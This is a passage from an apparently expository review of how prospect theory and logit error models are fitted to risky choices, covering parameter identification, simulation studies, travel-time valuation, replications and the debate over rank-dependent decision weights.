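| Choice | Value of the gamble | Value of the alternative | What the person did | Model's probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of $16 or $64, against a sure $30 | 22.99 | 19.95 | took the gamble | 65% |
| Equal chances of winning $250 or losing $100, against nothing | −4.57 | 0 | refused | 71% |
| 5% chance of $100, against a sure $5 | 7.57 | 4.12 | took the gamble | 67% |

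The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability that the model gives to all of the answers together. Here it is $0.65 \times 0.71 \times 0.67$, or 0.31. If we lower the loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ from 2.25 to 1.5 and change nothing else, the coin toss becomes attractive, the probability of refusing it drops to 5 per cent, and the likelihood drops to 0.02. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameters that make this product as large as possible. In practice the computer adds logarithms:

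$$\ln L = \sum_t \left[\,y_t \ln P_t + (1-y_t)\ln(1-P_t)\,\right]$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option in question $t$ and 0 otherwise. In cumulative prospect theory the search usually covers five numbers: the curvature $\alpha$, the loss aversion $\lambda$, a weighting parameter for gains, another for losses, and the precision.

Fitting these models to one person's choices often goes wrong. Somebody who refuses every gamble that includes a loss gets an infinite estimate of $\lambda$, because a larger value always fits a little better. An analyst can avoid this by fitting one set of parameters to everybody's choices, but that treats differences in taste as noise. A hierarchical model lies between individual and pooled fitting. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a population distribution, and it estimates the distribution and the individual parameters together.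 The calculation is the same as in the mixed logit, except that it averages over several parameters instead of $r$ alone.

A hierarchical model pulls each person's estimate toward those of the rest of the population. This gives a finite estimate for the person with the infinite $\lambda$, but it also makes people who really are extreme look less so. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) simulated choosers whose precision was known and estimated it with a Bayesian method, in which a prior distribution takes the place of the population. The estimates were right on average, but too low for the most consistent choosers and too high for the least consistent.

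### A new value function, the old error

Decision weights and reference points change $V$ but not the logit error, so most of the problems described in earlier sections remain.

Rank-dependent weights were meant to stop models from predicting that people prefer dominated gambles. With the 1992 parameters, a 20 per cent chance of 100 dollars has a value of 15.0, and a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars with a 10 per cent chance of 45 dollars has a value of 12.8. The first gamble dominates the second, so this order is correct. At precision 0.2, however, the logit formula still predicts that people pick the second gamble 39 per cent of the time.

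Stakes affect choice probabilities as much as before, because multiplying every payoff by $k$ multiplies all value differences by $k^{\alpha}$. With payoffs of 160, 640 and 300 dollars, the chance of taking the gamble in the first row of the table rises from 65 to 99 per cent.

The reversal also remains with decision weights. Suppose two people with the same weights choose between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability one in ten and 1 dollar otherwise. At precision 10, a person with $\alpha = 0.3$ takes the gamble 15 per cent of the time, while a person with $\alpha = 0.1$ takes it 31 per cent of the time, even though the second person's value function is more curved and should make them more cautious.

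Finally, the size of the precision parameter still depends on the scale of utility, which changes with the curvature parameter $\alpha$. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example with equal chances of 80 or 20. A risk-averse person with $\alpha = 0.8$ values this gamble at about 48, and a risk-seeking person with $\alpha = 1.2$ values it at about 52. If each is offered a sure amount 2 below their own valuation, then at precision 1 the first person takes the gamble 68 per cent of the time and the second 99 per cent. The second person's precision has to fall to 0.15 for their rate to drop to 68 per cent. The two people are then equally inconsistent in money terms, but the first person's precision is almost seven times as high.

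### Parameters that do each other's work

Precision multiplies a difference whose size depends on $\alpha$, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Olschewski and colleagues found an example among gambles that other researchers had already used. In one question, the first option is a 37 per cent chance of 18 and otherwise 41, and the second is a 2 per cent chance of 8 and otherwise 56. In another, the first option is a 76 per cent chance of 27 and otherwise 47, and the second is a 12 per cent chance of 29 and otherwise 45. A person with $\alpha = 0.8$ and precision 0.12 chooses the second option 74 per cent of the time in the first question and 63 per cent in the second. So does a person with $\alpha = 1.2$ and precision 0.0188. We can't tell from these choices whether someone is risk-averse or risk-seeking, because both kinds of people prefer the same options and differ only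 in how strongly. Adding pairs on which they prefer different options solves this problem.

Decision weights add a second trade-off, between curvature and weighting. Suppose that every gamble in an experiment pays either a prize $x$ or nothing. Its certainty equivalent is then

$$CE = x\; w(p)^{1/\alpha}$$

so valuations reveal only the combination $w(p)^{1/\alpha}$. A person with $\alpha = 0.88$ and a weight of 0.421 on an even chance values an even chance of 100 dollars at 37.40. Somebody with a straight value function and a weight of 0.374 gives the same answer, and would do so for any prize. Asking about other probabilities doesn't help by itself, since every curvature can be paired with a weighting function that produces the same valuations throughout. The one-parameter formulas of Prelec and of Tversky and Kahneman exclude most of these pairings, but only by assumption.

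Gambles whose lower payoff is above zero do distinguish the two people. The first values a 50-50 chance of 50 or 100 dollars at 70.53 dollars, and the second values it at 68.69 dollars. The gap is less than two dollars, so the analyst will need many answers if they are noisy.

Estimating loss aversion ($\lambda$) requires gambles that mix gains and losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices by language models, points out that when every payoff is a loss, $\lambda$ multiplies every value, so the choice probability depends on $\lambda$ and precision only through their product. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) makes the same argument. An analyst who pools gain-only and loss-only questions and assumes one precision for both can still get an estimate of $\lambda$, but it will measure only how much more consistently people choose among losses than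 among gains.

A mixed gamble on a coin toss multiplies the value of the loss by $\lambda\,w^-(0.5)$, so such gambles alone can't separate a dislike of losses from a heavy weight on them. The analyst also needs gain-only and loss-only gambles to estimate the weights. If the value function has one curvature for gains, $\alpha$, and another for losses, $\beta$, then $\lambda$ also depends on the currency unit. Recording the payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by $100^{\alpha-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a $\lambda$ of 2 becomes 3.2, although the choices are the same. De Palma and colleagues call the empirical separation of loss aversion from utility "a subtle issue", which seems to understate the difficulty.

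### How well can an experiment recover known tastes?

The true parameters of real participants are unknown, so Olschewski and colleagues simulated people whose parameters they had chosen. They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 or 1.2 and set precision so that about 80 per cent of choices went to the better option, which is typical of real participants. They then simulated 60 choices, estimated $\alpha$ and precision from them, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of three sets of questions. The model had no decision weights, so these were the only two parameters to recover.

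The first set consisted of random pairs of gambles. The second was a published set of 60 pairs that excludes dominated gambles and very lopsided comparisons. The third was built for the study and contains only pairs for which the preferred gamble changes between $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 2.8$.

| Set of questions | Average error in $\alpha$ | Estimates of $\alpha$ wrong by more than 0.2 | Average overestimate of precision |
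|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 46% | 72% | over 400% |
| Published set, no dominated gambles | 21% | 42% | over 100% |
| Pairs with a switch in preference | 12% | 17% | about 40% |

An error of 0.2 in $\alpha$ is enough to make a person with $\alpha = 0.8$ look risk neutral. With the random pairs, about 35 per cent of the estimates put people on the wrong side of risk neutrality. The estimates of $\alpha$ and precision had a correlation of about −0.7, as we would expect if an error in one offsets an error in the other.

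Olschewski and colleagues then tried four ways of putting value differences on a common scale: rescaling the expected utilities in the whole experiment to run from 0 to 1, rescaling the payoffs in the same way, using certainty equivalents, and dividing each difference by the spread of the two gambles' utilities. All four nearly removed the correlation and greatly improved the estimates of precision. None improved the estimate of $\alpha$ when the questions were good. Rescaling the expected utilities raised the average error in $\alpha$ from 12 to 26 per cent, while dividing by the spread left it at 12.

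The choice of scale therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. For estimating curvature alone, good questions matter more than any rescaling, and about 180 of them bring the average error down to 5 per cent. Comparing how consistent people are also requires a common scale. With 180 good questions, the average error in precision is 14 per cent with a common scale and 40 per cent without one. Sixty different questions did better than 15 questions asked four times each, even for measuring consistency.

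These are best cases, because the simulated people followed the fitted model exactly. Olschewski and colleagues expect cumulative prospect theory, which has more parameters, to do worse. They also cite a 2014 comparison by Broomell and Bhatia in which sets of gambles designed for prospect theory recovered its parameters no better than random sets did.

### The error term can decide the weights

*Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* (Drichoutis and Lusk, 2014) fits expected utility and rank-dependent utility, with several error terms, to students' choices between gambles, treating the whole sample as one person. The students completed a popular task by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which each question offers a safer gamble on 2 or 1.60 euros and a riskier one on 3.85 or 0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same in both gambles and rises from 10 to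 100 per cent over ten questions. The students then answered another ten questions with payoffs five times as large. Dropping 16 people who failed a comprehension check left 84 students and 1,680 choices.

They tested each version by leaving out one student, fitting the model to the other 83, and calculating the probability the fitted model gave to the missing student's choices. They repeated this for every student and added up the logarithms of these probabilities, so a total closer to zero means a better prediction. The table shows three of the error terms, all with the logistic function. The weights in the fourth column follow from the fitted parameters.

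| Error term | $r$, expected utility | $r$, rank-dependent | Decision weight of a 50% chance | Prediction score, expected utility | Prediction score, rank-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 | −747.6 | −747.7 |
| Contextual utility | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −729.0 | −715.8 |
| Logit on the logarithm of value | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.24 | −759.8 | −707.1 |

Under expected utility, the three versions give similar estimates of how cautious the students are. Under rank-dependent utility, the same choices are explained differently depending on the version. The students have either a concave utility function and almost undistorted probabilities, a linear utility function and a tendency to cut their chances by nearly half or more, or a convex utility function and a strongly bent weighting function. A researcher who used only the ordinary logit would conclude that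 decision weights add nothing, although they add a lot in the other two versions.

The design of the task explains much of this. A person is indifferent between the two gambles when

$$w(p)\,[u(3.85)-u(2)] = (1-w(p))\,[u(1.60)-u(0.10)]$$

Suppose this happens at a 60 per cent chance of the higher payoff. Then $r$ is 0.41 if the person doesn't distort probabilities, and 0.07 if they have Tversky and Kahneman's weights. The questions with larger payoffs don't help distinguish the two explanations, because the factor of five cancels under CRRA utility. The only remaining evidence is how gradually people move from the safer gamble to the riskier one as the chance rises, and how that differs between small and large payoffs. Different error terms imply different patterns for both, so the choice of error term determines the estimated weights.

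The best predictions came from a mixture in which each choice follows expected utility with probability 32 per cent and rank-dependent utility otherwise, with contextual utility and normal errors. Its score was −705.6, hardly better than the −707.1 in the table, and the simpler model did better on one standard measure of fit. The differences per choice are also small. The worst of the 15 versions gave the students' choices an average probability of 64 per cent, and the best gave them 66. A model with one set of parameters for everybody can't do much better, because it has no information about the tastes of the student left out of the fit. The test also used the same gambles throughout, so it doesn't show which version would predict best for new ones.

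### What a low precision means

A low precision is a sign of careless choice, as economists often read it, only if the fitted formula is right about the person's tastes. Someone who follows cumulative prospect theory without error takes the sure 3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's first problem and the chance of 4,000 in the scaled one. The best-fitting expected-utility logit gives these two choices probabilities of 85 and 39 per cent, which makes a perfectly consistent person look noisy.

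In *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026) measured how much this matters by combining four studies with 1,650 participants. Participants repeatedly divided a budget between two assets, whose prices changed from round to round. Each asset paid out in one of two equally likely events. For each person, they estimated CRRA utility with Gul's disappointment aversion and a dispersion parameter, the inverse of precision.

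They compared the dispersion with two other measures taken from the same choices, inconsistency and poor fit. If a person picks one bundle when another is affordable, and later does the opposite, no utility function can explain both choices. Inconsistency is how much of the budgets the analyst must disregard to remove such contradictions. Poor fit is the further amount the analyst must disregard if the person's tastes have to follow the disappointment-aversion formula. A method by Yoram Halevy and colleagues separates the two.

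Inconsistency and poor fit both predicted dispersion. Poor fit did so even among the 208 people whose choices contained no detectable contradiction. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi estimated the relationship on three of the studies and used it to predict dispersion in the fourth, a representative Dutch panel. The two measures together explained 82 per cent of the variation in dispersion between people in that panel, while inconsistency alone explained 33 per cent.

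Poor fit and dispersion both measure how badly the same formula describes the same person's choices, so they were bound to be closely related, and the 82 per cent is unsurprising. The exercise does show that the relationship is stable from one population to another. A simulation gives cleaner evidence of the cause. Simulated investors who first guaranteed themselves up to 10 tokens in either event, and then put everything else into the cheaper asset, had a dispersion of 0.217. Investors who followed the fitted formula, and contradicted themselves just as rarely, had a dispersion of 0.034. Making the formula-followers much less consistent raised their dispersion only to 0.121.

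In a prospect theory logit, a difference in precision between two groups, such as students and pensioners, may mean only that the formula fits one group better. In the two studies that measured cognitive ability, people with higher scores had lower dispersion, but most of this association disappeared once Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi allowed for inconsistency. At least this part of the noise therefore seems to come from the chooser rather than from a poor fit of the formula.

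### Late trains and toll roads

Transport planners were early users of these models outside the laboratory, since choosing between roads or trains with uncertain travel times is a choice under risk. Hensher, Greene and Li (2011), in *Embedding risk attitude and decision weights in non-linear logit*, included both utility curvature and decision weights in a logit model of commuters' choices, and estimated the value commuters place on saving time.

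Bouscasse and de Lapparent published a fuller comparison in 2020, *A rank-dependent utility approach to model intra- and inter-individual heterogeneity*. They asked 1,788 people in the Rhône-Alpes region of France to choose between two trains and a car for a recent trip, and collected 8,933 hypothetical choices. Each option had a price, a normal travel time, a possible delay of 10, 15 or 30 minutes, and a 5, 10 or 20 per cent chance of that delay. The linear model includes travel time only as an average. The others allow a nonlinear response to travel time, and some also weight the chance of a delay, with separate weights for trains and cars. All of them are nested logit models, which allow the errors for the two trains to be correlated.

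| Version | Log-likelihood | Value of an hour saved by train | Value of an hour saved by car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in average time | −6,641 | €12.53 | €13.40 |
| Expected utility | −6,607 | €12.68 | €15.36 |
| Rank-dependent, $w(p)=p^{\delta}$ | −6,601 | €12.83 | €15.20 |
| Rank-dependent, Tversky and Kahneman's $w$ | −6,614 | €12.63 | €15.41 |

Most of the gain in fit comes from curvature, which lets the value of an hour fall from about 53 euros on a ten-minute trip to 7 euros on a five-hour one. A linear model can't capture this drop. The decision weights add little to the fit and change the value of time by less than 20 cents.

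The weights are hard to believe. With the power function, $\delta$ is 0.233 for trains and 4.78 for cars, so a 5 per cent chance of a late train counts as if it were 50 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of a late car counts for almost nothing. Bouscasse and de Lapparent had found in interviews that passengers feel trapped on a late train while drivers feel in control, and they take the weights as evidence that people misjudge the odds. But the model multiplies the weight by the disutility of the delay. If people hate a minute of waiting on a stationary train more than a minute of driving, the model can capture this only through the weight.

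In the last row, the reported log-likelihood of the rank-dependent model is 7 points lower than that of expected utility. Its maximum can't be lower, because the model includes expected utility as a special case. The search apparently stopped before it reached the best fit, which makes the estimated weights in that version unreliable. As a quick check for this problem in simple models, Drichoutis and Lusk suggest fitting both the logit and the probit and looking for large disagreements.

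The choice of formula has a larger effect on the value of time on toll roads. Hensher (2019), in *Behavioural Realism*, fitted the 2011 approach to choices between toll and free routes, with stated chances of arriving early, on time or late. The weighting parameter was 1.08, not statistically distinguishable from 1, at which the weighting function is a straight line. The value of time was $13.38 an hour. A model in which drivers compare each route's time and cost with the worst on offer fitted better and gave $15.83. Combining the two models fitted better still and gave $17.73, with a weighting parameter of 1.39.

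Toll revenue forecasts depend heavily on the estimated value of travel time savings. *Estimating values of travel time savings for toll roads* (2012) applied the non-linear model to two other sets of toll-road choices and found that the linear model overestimates what drivers will pay to save time. But in the French data, the linear model gave a lower value for car trips than any of the alternatives with a single set of parameters for everyone. A planner therefore can't correct a linear forecast by a standard amount, and has to fit the alternatives to local data.

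## How well do decision weights and reference points stand up to tests?

Fitting a model always produces some set of decision weights, even when the choices may have another explanation, such as train passengers' dislike of waiting. Better evidence comes from studies that don't begin with a fitted formula. Some ask new people the original questions, some change one feature of a gamble that should matter under the theory, and some test predictions on gambles that weren't used to build the model. The patterns that Kahneman and Tversky described have held up well, but cumulative prospect theory has held up less well as an explanation of them.

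### The 1979 questions in nineteen countries

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. They scaled the sums to local household income, kept the payoffs hypothetical as in 1979, and gave everyone all 17 questions in random order.

Of the 16 questions that had shown a clear preference in 1979, 15 showed a clear preference in the same direction when the answers were pooled. Country by country, 81 per cent of the effects reappeared, with the lowest rate, 69 per cent, in Chile. The effects were smaller than in the original study in 77 per cent of cases.

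Kahneman and Tversky's argument rested on comparisons between pairs of questions, and 12 of these 13 comparisons replicated. The comparison between the two bonus problems with identical final wealth replicated in every country. This is some of the strongest evidence for reference points, at least in choices about hypothetical money.

Using real money may affect these tests, because losses in a laboratory usually come out of cash that the experimenter has just handed over. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, which tested the parts of the theory together, found that most participants "locally asset integrate", meaning that they subtract the loss from the cash and treat the result as a smaller gain.

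The weakest result came from a famous choice between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The share preferring the larger prize fell from 65 per cent in 1979 to 51 per cent in 2019, and most of the quarter of the sample recruited through a paid website preferred the smaller one. The common ratio effect still survived, because most people took the sure 3,000 in the paired question. When the researchers turned the same two gambles into losses, the expected reversal appeared in only 16 per cent of the countries, which is unsurprising because people who are indifferent between the gambles have no preference to reverse.

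Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of people's pairs of answers and expected utility for 44 per cent. Part of this gap arises because prospect theory allows more combinations of answers. Two answers can combine in four ways, and in a typical comparison prospect theory allows three of them and expected utility allows two. If people answered by tossing a coin, prospect theory would therefore account for 75 per cent of pairs and expected utility for 50 per cent. Prospect theory did much better than these chance levels, and expected utility did worse.

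Most of these questions use gambles with only one nonzero payoff. The 1979 theory and the cumulative one give such gambles the same value, $w(p)\,v(x)$. The replication therefore supports curved weights and a reference point, but provides almost no evidence on whether weights depend on rank.

### Moving an outcome up the ranking

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, devised a test of rank alone. Take a gamble that pays 24 dollars with a 30 per cent chance, 18 dollars with a 30 per cent chance, and a third amount $X$ with a 40 per cent chance. Now raise the 24 dollars to 29. By how much could we cut the 18 dollars and leave the person just as well off? Call this cut $k$. If value is roughly linear over such small changes,

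$$\frac{k}{5} \approx \frac{\pi_{24}}{\pi_{18}}$$

where $\pi_{24}$ and $\pi_{18}$ are the decision weights of the two payoffs. $X$ is the same before and after the change, so it can affect $k$ only by changing the ranks of the other two payoffs.

With Tversky and Kahneman's weights for gains, the effect should be very large. If $X$ is 31 dollars, the 24-dollar payoff ranks in the middle and has a weight of $w(0.7) - w(0.4) = 0.164$. The 18-dollar payoff ranks last and has a weight of 0.466, so $k$ should be 1.76 dollars. If $X$ falls to 22 dollars, the 24-dollar payoff becomes the best and its weight rises to 0.318, so $k$ should increase to 3.41 dollars. Under expected utility, or if each probability is weighted separately, $k$ should be 5 dollars whatever $X$ is, or a little less if the value function is curved.

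Participants' answers hardly changed as $X$ crossed the 24-dollar payoff. The change in $k$ was at most 3 per cent, and the data ruled out changes of more than 7 per cent. Weights estimated in the usual way predicted that $k$ would fall by between 22 and 46 per cent.

Rank would make no difference if the weighting function were nearly straight, so Bernheim and Sprenger also kept the ranks fixed and varied the probabilities. The implied function was clearly curved, with an average slope 19 per cent lower between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Under cumulative prospect theory, a curved function should make rank matter, but people responded to changes in rank as if the function were straight. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, which uses expectations as reference points, predicts a similar jump in $k$ and also fails the test.

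Going back to a separate weight for each probability doesn't help either. In a further experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split one payoff into two nearly equal ones, each with half the probability. Separate weights predict that the split raises the gamble's value, and cumulative prospect theory predicts almost no change, but the value dropped. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with many outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand.

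### The defence of rank

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment*, replied within months that the experiment had measured heuristics rather than preferences. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, develops the argument. The gambles in each choice differed by only a few dollars, so participants answering a long series of near-identical questions had little reason to think hard. Frank Ramsey had warned in 1931 that people can't be bothered with trifles. And since $X$ appears in both gambles, people may ignore it, and then its rank can't influence their choices.

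Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, answered with seven new versions and about 700 participants. They trained people on the odds, cut most versions to nine decisions, and multiplied the payoffs by up to 16. In some tasks they also lowered $X$ by a dollar in one of the two gambles, so that there was no common payoff to cancel. The table compares two versions with the prediction from Tversky and Kahneman's weights and linear value. The last column divides the answers by four for comparison with a 5-dollar raise.

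| Rank of $X$ | Predicted $k$ | Observed, 5-dollar raise | Observed, all payoffs four times larger and a 20-dollar raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $10.24 | $4.25 | $3.42 |
| Middle | $3.41 | $4.27 | $3.52 |
| Highest | $1.76 | $4.35 | $4.07 |

Averaged over all seven versions, the difference between the middle and highest ranks was 1 per cent, with a standard error of 3.

The dispute now centres on the last column. Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, calls it the only version with both real money and a difference large enough to matter, and thinks it shows rank dependence. The change from 3.52 to 4.07 is about twice its standard error. But an inverse-S curve predicts that $k$ should fall by almost half as $X$ becomes the best payoff, whereas here it rises, which would fit a pessimistic weighting function. A single result of this size among seven versions could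 also easily be chance, and a version with hypothetical money and an 80-dollar raise showed no similar change.

Wakker also cites a 2007 experiment with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used larger differences and mostly supported rank dependence, though it found some violations. It is unclear how much larger the differences were. According to the 2023 article, they were never below 20 euros, while the 2024 note gives them in guilders, with an average worth about 13 dollars in 2021.

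The objection to giving each probability a separate weight is stronger. Suppose a gamble has 99 slightly different payoffs, each just above 1 dollar and each with a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise pays nothing. Using this method with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, Wakker calculates that the gamble is worth 6.90 dollars, more than six times its best payoff. A dislike of gambles with many outcomes would have to be enormous to offset that. Wakker lists 59 published findings that conflict with prospect theory but still considers it the best descriptive theory available. For gambles with three or more payoffs, the cumulative version can fairly be described the same way. The case for curved weights is much better for gambles with a single prize, where rank makes no difference.

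### Predicting choices nobody has fitted

In the largest test of prediction, published in 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices between nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles and used machine learning to search for the formula that best predicted them. Models with a curved value function and decision weights predicted better than expected utility. The most accurate model treated payoffs and probabilities differently depending on the pair of gambles on offer, which a single weighting function can't do.

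Letting decision weights depend on the rank of outcomes doesn't seem to improve prediction much. Gonzalez and Wu (2022), in *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory*, used estimated weights to predict new choices under the 1979 rule and the cumulative one. Wakker counts their study and Peterson's among several suggesting that weights based only on each outcome's own probability predict students' choices about as well as rank-dependent weights, for gambles with up to about four outcomes.

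A model can also predict well for the wrong reason. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 people to choose which of two customers should get a promotion. In one problem, the promotion raises customer A's chance of buying from 10 to 11 per cent, or customer B's from 5 to 10 per cent. Each option implies a gamble on zero, one or two sales, but half the participants never saw the odds of these gambles. Prospect theory applied to the gambles still predicted their choices well, though they probably did not work out three probabilities for each option and then distort them. Simpler formulas based on the size of the increase and the customer's final chance of buying described their choices without assuming these calculations. The other participants saw the odds, and adding a prospect-theory term to the simpler formulas explained how this changed their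 choices.

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asks how few simple rules could account for each person's choices. The study uses eight rules with no parameters to fit. One picks the gamble with the better worst case, another picks the gamble with the higher most likely payoff, and others are based on salience, regret or disappointment. One rule always picks the left option and another always picks the right, so every choice fits at least one rule. An index is close to 1 when a single rule can account for nearly all of a person's choices. Seror then fits a standard model to each person's choices, simulates new choices from it, and checks whether they are as concentrated on a few rules as the real ones.

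The largest data set has 686 people, each with at least 400 choices. For 61.5 per cent of them, choices were more concentrated than fitted cumulative prospect theory could explain. The figure was 52.9 per cent for BEAST, the leading predictive model for this kind of problem. Salience, the most likely payoff and regret together accounted for 82 per cent of the excess concentration.

But the excess is small, 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the left and right rules alone produce an average of about 0.52. When Seror allowed for chance in which problems people saw, the share for cumulative prospect theory fell from 62 to 23 per cent. The library of rules also leaves out probability weighting, because a weighting function needs a fitted parameter. So the study shows that fitted prospect theory misses some structure in people's choices, but it can't show that a few rules make weights unnecessary.

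Reference points did much better in the same study. In Baillon and colleagues' Moldovan data, 14 per cent of participants made choices that were more concentrated than cumulative prospect theory could explain. The share fell to 1.4 per cent when the model let each person follow whichever of the six reference-point rules suited them best.

People also differ in whether probability weights matter to them. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave people Allais-type problems and varied which payoffs of the two gambles occurred together. This pairing should affect choices under salience theory but not under prospect theory. Overall, both probability weighting and the pairing affected choices. The study classified 38 per cent of people as prospect-theory types, whose choices depended mainly on the probabilities. A model with one set of weights for everybody therefore describes a mixed population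 in which these people are a minority.

### Weights as blurred odds

People who treat a 10 per cent chance as though it were 17 or 18 per cent may understand the odds but care more about some percentage points than others. Several economists now suspect that the cause is perception or arithmetic instead. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed in 2021 that people work from noisy mental impressions of the numbers in a gamble and compensate by relying on experience. Ferdinand Vieider (2024) and Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) developed related explanations of why people respond too weakly to probabilities.

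A small example shows how this can distort the weights. Suppose someone reads "10 per cent" but keeps only a rough impression of it, and the chances they usually meet centre on one in three. If the impression counts for 60 per cent of their best guess and the usual chance for 40 per cent, 10 per cent becomes 19 and 90 per cent becomes 67, so small chances become too large and large ones too small. The same rule also wrongly gives an impossible event a 13 per cent chance.

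The usual models avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, 1 and 2 per cent are far apart while 51 and 52 per cent are close together, which matches how people seem to perceive them, and impossibility and certainty stay where they are. If $p_0$ is the usual chance and $\beta$ is the weight on the impression, the typical guess $w(p)$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{w(p)}{1-w(p)} = \beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\beta)\,\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

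Here $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise in the impression and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the chances the person is used to, both measured in log odds. More noise means a smaller $\beta$. In the table, $p_0$ is one-third.

| Stated chance | Tversky and Kahneman's weight | Blurred odds, $\beta = 0.6$ | Blurred odds, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.215 |
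| 25% | 0.291 | 0.282 | 0.298 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.431 | 0.398 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.739 | 0.614 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.806 |

At $\beta = 0.6$, the result is very close to the 1992 curve, even though this person has no special feelings about small chances or certainty.

Choices are random in this model without a Gumbel term, because a person's impression of a probability differs from one occasion to the next. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a 10 per cent chance feels like between 11 and 25 per cent about two-thirds of the time. A person who values money linearly would then choose a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars over a sure 12 dollars 79 per cent of the time, and over a sure 25 dollars 16 per cent of the time. The noise that makes these choices vary also distorts the probability weights, whereas a prospect theory logit treats random choice and probability weighting as unrelated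 and gives each its own parameter.

This model still has the logit's problem with dominance. If a person forms separate impressions of a 10 per cent and an 11 per cent chance of the same prize, it predicts they will pick the worse one 46 per cent of the time. Avoiding this requires assuming that people compare the two chances directly when the prizes match.

The account predicts that people who are less sure of their judgement should respond less to changes in probability, which an explanation based on tastes doesn't predict. Enke and Graeber found this pattern when they asked people how certain they were of their decisions. But Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, found that low confidence went with stronger responses to changes in the numbers when people chose between gambles, and with weaker responses only in matching tasks without risk.

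### Gambles with the risk taken out

In an experiment published in 2024, Ryan Oprea tried to separate tastes from faulty arithmetic. Each gamble was a set of 100 boxes of money and paid the contents of one box drawn at random. Its "deterministic mirror" had the same boxes but paid their total divided by 100. If ten boxes hold 100 dollars each and the rest are empty, the gamble gives a 10 per cent chance of 100 dollars, while the mirror always pays 10 dollars.

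People valued mirrors in much the same way as gambles, overvaluing those with a few winning boxes and undervaluing those with many. Risk preferences can't explain this pattern in mirrors, because mirrors involve no risk. Oprea concluded that theories of risk preference designed to explain these patterns are "unlikely to contain much normative content", so economists shouldn't use them to judge what is good for people.

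In 2025, Banki and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the pattern in the mirrors came disproportionately from people who had made mistakes in the comprehension quiz. They may have mistaken the mirrors for gambles and applied their ordinary attitudes to risk. Oprea replied that people who make quiz mistakes are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. Their accuracy also improved over the four quiz questions, so the feedback seemed to have cleared up the confusion.

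Bernheim and colleagues tested both replies with new data. If quiz mistakes identified people who take shortcuts everywhere, those people should also show the usual patterns more strongly in real gambles. Instead, the patterns were slightly stronger among people who made no mistakes, although Oprea's own data point somewhat the other way. The feedback did not clear up the confusion either. People who had failed quiz questions about the riskless tasks were still more likely to misread those tasks later.

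### Which risky choices are mistakes?

This dispute was part of a larger study by Bernheim and colleagues, which compared three ways of deciding whether a choice could be improved, meaning that someone with the same aims and information but better judgement would choose differently. The 999 participants in the main experiment chose, for example, between a sure 23 or 25 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 30. The sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's average payoff in half the cases and a dollar below it in the other half, so a person who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time. In other tasks the researchers divided both chances by five. The riskless versions had the same layout, but every ticket in a bag paid the same sum, such as $0.8 \times 30$ dollars.

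One method tests understanding by having participants fill in a table of chances and payoffs for each option. Of the tables for gambles, 11 per cent contained a mistake. People who filled them in correctly chose a sure sum over a gamble 75 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the rest, and they showed a larger common ratio effect. By this test, misunderstanding explains neither caution nor the common ratio effect. But in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known, the tables failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices, so they probably miss some bad choices between gambles too.

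Another method uses people's confidence in their choices. People chose the safer option 43 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. The common ratio effect was 19 percentage points among the confident choices and reversed among the others. If low confidence identifies bad choices, then the mistake is choosing the riskier option.

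Oprea looked for the common ratio effect in riskless tasks, where it must be an error. People picked the option that needed no calculation 64 per cent of the time, and the effect was 14 points, against 17 points for real gambles. This implies that the cautious choice is the mistake in real gambles too.

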